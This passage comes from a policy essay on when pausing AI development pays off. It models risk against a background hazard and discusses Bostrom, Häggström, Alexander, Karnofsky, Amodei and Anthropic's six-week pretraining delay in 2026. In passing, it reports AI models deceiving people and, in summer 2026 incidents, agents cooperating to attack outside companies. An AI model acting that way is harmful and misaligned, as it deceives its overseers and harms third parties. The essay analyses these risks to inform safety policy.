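and P₀ is the chance of catastrophe today. The first factor is the chance that AI arrives safely, and the second is the chance of surviving the wait. Waiting slightly longer lowers the risk from AI at a rate of rP a year, but puts the good outcome, which has a chance of 1 − P, at risk from the background hazard. So waiting pays as long as rP is greater than m(1 − P), and it stops paying once P has fallen to m/(m + r).

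This example assumes a starting risk from AI of 20 percent and a background hazard of 1 percent a year. It also assumes the strong version of the claim, with readiness reducing the AI risk by only 0.5 percent of its current level each year until capabilities are visible. Waiting during that period lowers the AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the background hazard lowers the chance of a good outcome by about 0.8 points. Waiting would improve the overall odds only if the AI risk were above 67 percent, so it never does when the risk starts at 20 percent. A one-year delay reduces the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 79.3 percent.

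If the systems are visible and the rate is 15 percent a year, the first year of waiting raises the chance of a good outcome from 80 to 82 percent. Further waiting keeps raising that chance until about 7.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 6.25 percent and the chance of a good outcome has reached 86.8 percent. Most of the improvement comes in the first four years, which bring the chance to 85.5 percent.

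With these numbers, a year of delay is worth more after capabilities are visible than before. But the numbers are guesses, and the two rates are based on the assumption that readiness follows visibility, so the calculation can't be evidence for that assumption. It can show how much the conclusion depends on each guess.

The starting risk of 20 percent is about the same as Scott Alexander's own estimate, in *Pause For Thought* (2023), of the chance that AI destroys the world. Many people would choose a very different figure. At 5 percent, the risk would already be below the stopping point of 6.25 percent, so waiting would not be worthwhile even with visible systems.

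The rates matter most but have the least evidence behind them. At a starting risk of 20 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, readiness must cut the risk by 4 percent a year for waiting to break even. Someone who holds the moderate version of the claim, and thinks that early drafts and trained people achieve at least that much, should favor delay even before any capabilities are visible.

Which background hazard to use depends partly on ethics. About 0.75 percent of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day. Bostrom uses 2.5 percent because he assumes the average person has 40 more years to live. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would count only extinction from causes other than advanced AI, which might be 0.1 percent a year or less. The table shows the best wait for each hazard, again assuming a starting risk of 20 percent.

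| Background hazard a year | Readiness cuts the risk by 0.5% a year | Readiness cuts the risk by 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36 years | 23 years |
| 1% | No wait | 7.8 years |
| 2.5% | No wait | 2.2 years |

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, waiting remains worthwhile for decades even though readiness barely grows. The strong version of the claim therefore makes early delay worthless only if the background hazard is also fairly high.

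In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström (2026), who has long admired Bostrom's work, sharply criticizes Bostrom's paper. His main complaint is also about whom to count. He objects that the analysis leaves out future generations, although many living people care about them, and that it treats people's interests almost entirely as a matter of how long and how well they live. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

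Bostrom says he takes only the perspective of existing people and leaves the other perspective for later work. That is legitimate, but Häggström is right that the choice of perspective matters a great deal. In the table, replacing Bostrom's hazard with one that counts only extinction raises the best wait from 2.2 to 23 years with visible systems, and from zero to 36 years without them.

#### Adding the readiness lag

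The illustration assumes that readiness starts growing quickly on the day a capability becomes visible, which is too optimistic about institutions. Suppose instead that the rate stays at 0.5 percent for the first three years after the systems become visible and then rises to 15 percent. With the 1 percent hazard, a long wait still helps and can raise the chance of a good outcome to 84.3 percent. But any wait shorter than about four years is worse than no wait, because it ends before institutions have prepared enough to offset the background hazard.

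A pause of six months might therefore be extremely useful to researchers and do almost nothing for governments, unless somebody shortens the lag beforehand.

### What a year of early preparation has to achieve

So far, the early year's only effect has been to lower the risk slightly. In practice, it might also produce more drafts, standards and specialists, which would help institutions move faster once the systems are visible. To include this, suppose that developers hold AI back for a year before capabilities are visible, and that the preparation done in that year raises the later rate above 15 percent.

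With a starting risk of 20 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, an early year of delay is worthwhile if it adds just over 2 percentage points to the later rate, bringing it to slightly more than 17 percent. That would make later progress about one-seventh faster. A second early year would have to add another 2.4 points, because each further increase in the rate helps less than the one before. If there is a readiness lag, an early year is also worthwhile if it shortens the lag by a year.

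These thresholds optimistically assume that society will later wait as long as it should. If rivalry between companies or countries allows only one year of waiting once the systems are visible, the early year has to add about 4.5 points instead of 2, because there is less time for the faster progress to make a difference.

Nobody has measured how much early preparation speeds up later work. Given the definitions, measurements and trained people that existed before ChatGPT, an improvement of one-seventh seems possible from the first year of serious work. It seems much less likely from the tenth, when specialists would mostly be revising earlier drafts for systems they still hadn't seen.

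However, the thresholds apply only to a year in which somebody holds AI back. Most early preparation happens in years that would have passed anyway, so it adds nothing to the background hazard and only has to be worth the money spent on it. So someone can think an early delay would be a mistake and still want governments to start preparing at once. The claim that readiness follows visible capabilities is a much better argument against delaying early than against preparing early, and people who use it often confuse the two.

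### Pausing now or pausing later

In 2023, people who all thought AI was dangerous debated whether to pause it, and disagreed about when a pause would help. According to Alexander's summary of the debate, hardly anyone wanted to defend the simplest proposal, a six-month pause starting right away, although many had signed an open letter asking for one. Companies might need six months to prepare for their next large models anyway, and better chips could make AI leap ahead when the pause ended.

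Alexander describes an alternative, the surgical pause, in which careful developers would save their lead until just before AI became dangerous, then stop for slightly less time than that lead. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, it could pause for just under two years. He admits that we might not know when AI is about to become dangerous or how large the lead is. This has become harder to judge since 2023, now that METR is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

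Another of Alexander's options, a regulatory pause, has more to do with readiness. Governments would hold back the most advanced models until an agency existed to check them, much as the US Food and Drug Administration checks medicines. The pause would end when the agency was ready, rather than when researchers had learned enough or a rival had caught up. Judging by the AI laws so far, that could take years.

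In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky agreed with people who wanted an immediate pause but was unsure about campaigning for one. He was then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that if everyone had shared his views, the world would have stopped making general AI more capable, building more chips for large training runs, and developing better algorithms for them. He thought researchers could already learn a huge amount from the models of 2023, and that models only modestly larger might be catastrophically dangerous.

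He worried that a campaign for a full pause would produce a partial one. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban on large training runs might leave companies free to improve existing models and stockpile chips. When the ban ended, perhaps because people had decided that its supporters "cried wolf", progress would be extraordinarily fast. He guessed that a US law against training models beyond the current size would probably be good if it had broad public support, even with weak enforcement at first. Executive orders that the next president would probably overturn seemed to him worse than nothing. This concern was realistic, since President Trump cancelled President Biden's order on AI in 2025.

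Karnofsky therefore favored getting developers to agree in advance on the conditions under which they would pause. People who disagree about how close the danger is can still agree on what they would do if it appeared. Governments could also use these conditions, because those that companies have already accepted are easier to put into law than ones legislators have to invent during a crisis.

Other people think that waiting for the right moment is a mistake. They argue that nobody can stop AI development on the day it becomes necessary, because agreeing on a pause and enforcing it would take time, and AI would keep getting more dangerous meanwhile. By the time everyone is confident that the models are dangerous, it will be very late to start arranging a pause. They add that much of the public already dislikes AI but believes nothing can stop it, so one successful pause would show people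 how much power their institutions have.

A related argument is that pausing gets harder as AI becomes more valuable. Companies that expect enormous profits from the next model will fight harder to build it and will judge its risks less well. AI good enough to speed up safety research will also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Small groups could then do in secret what once took a large laboratory. The growth of AI lobbying since ChatGPT fits this argument. Unemployment could make a pause easier, however, since voters who had lost their jobs to AI might want one badly enough to overcome the companies' opposition.

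Supporters of a later pause reasonably reply that willingness to pause may be limited, and that it would be a waste to use it up on systems that can't teach us much. One researcher suggested that an international pause might do ten times as much good once AI could help with the problems the pause was meant to solve, and that a pause soon after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful. A respondent questioned the assumption that there can be only one pause. An early pause could create the inspectors, agreements and precedent that a later one would need. It might also give researchers time to make AI better at philosophy and long-term strategy. A later pause would depend on those skills, and AI may learn them more slowly than mathematics or programming.

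Both sides can accept that researchers learn faster from more capable systems. They disagree mostly about an empirical political question, whether pausing early makes a later pause more or less likely. It is better to save the pause for later if each one makes governments and companies less willing to pause again. But if they get better at pausing with practice, they should start soon, even if the first pause teaches researchers very little.

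The illustration gives a rough measure of this disagreement. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that society will wait the full 7.8 years once the systems are visible, and that otherwise it won't wait at all. An early one-year pause is then worthwhile if it raises that chance to at least about 62 percent. But if the later pause would last only a year, the early one would have to raise the chance of that pause from 50 to 87 percent, which is a large effect for a precedent to have.

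Nobody has yet carried out a general pause in AI development, so there is little direct evidence on the premise. The open letter of 2023 is a small test of Bostrom's fear that an ignored warning makes people less willing to listen to the next one. No pause and no catastrophe followed, but by September 2026 the heads of several leading laboratories supported slowing down. The early call evidently didn't make a later one impossible, though it may not have helped much either, since the incidents of that summer were the main reason for the change. An ignored call also affects people much less than a pause they have lived through and found pointless, so the letter is weak evidence about the effects of a pause.

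### The slowdowns of 2026

Amodei sided with those who had wanted to wait when he called for a slower pace in September 2026. He wrote that pausing had "made little sense" in 2023 because it wasn't clear what anyone would have done with the time. Models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their dangers to learning about human psychology from bacteria. By 2026, he thought models had become an almost endless source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it for alignment.

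Amodei's argument is close to Bostrom's reason for pausing late, and it contradicts Karnofsky, who found the models of 2023 well worth studying. Amodei may be right about the behavior that worried him most in 2026, agents cooperating to attack outside companies, since no model of 2023 could have done that. But he leaves out what governments could have done with the time. An agency founded in 2023 would have had three years of experience by the summer of 2026. He mentions society's need for time to deliberate, but only briefly, after the technical argument.

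In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again called a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves its successors, and a power to hold back models that become more capable without becoming safer. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly better model to develop the next one.

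Amodei also announced that Anthropic, without a law requiring it, had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company moved pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He was also prepared to extend the delay, and Anthropic would try out a 14-day waiting period of its own (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

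He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is reasonable relative to Anthropic's lead, but the delay looks tiny when measured by how much later dangerous AI will arrive. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, so starting one training run later slows overall progress by much less than the length of the delay.

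Lifland says the estimate is probably slightly too low. His group wants a much greater slowdown than Anthropic does, and its forecasts depend on a model of how AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can check in advance. Still, the true figure would have to be more than ten times the estimate for the six-week delay to postpone the danger by even a month.

The waiting periods produce longer delays in the same forecasts because they would apply to each new model rather than to one training run. If Anthropic kept its 14-day period throughout the years when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. A period of 60 to 90 days would delay the research automation by about two months and the office automation by three and a half to five months. Even the longest of these delays is far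 shorter than the readiness lag of any major AI law so far.

The six weeks are therefore worth almost nothing as time for institutions, but they may be worth more inside the company. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to alignment and similar work, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Even if they returned to their old jobs after only six weeks, they would have done the equivalent of over eleven years of one person's work. The company could have moved them without delaying anything, but it would then have had fewer people for a training run that it was racing to finish.

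Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic is giving up by pausing. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would speak up if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. The evaluators Anthropic has admitted would be better placed than either reader to settle the question, provided the company lets them publish what they find.

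Lifland thinks it is right to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so no company or country could gain enough time by giving up its lead. Amodei's second essay mentions international coordination much less than one would expect if he agreed. Lifland still welcomes the 14-day waiting period, partly because it lets a company practice slowing down. If early pauses make later ones easier, that practice could matter more than the few weeks gained.
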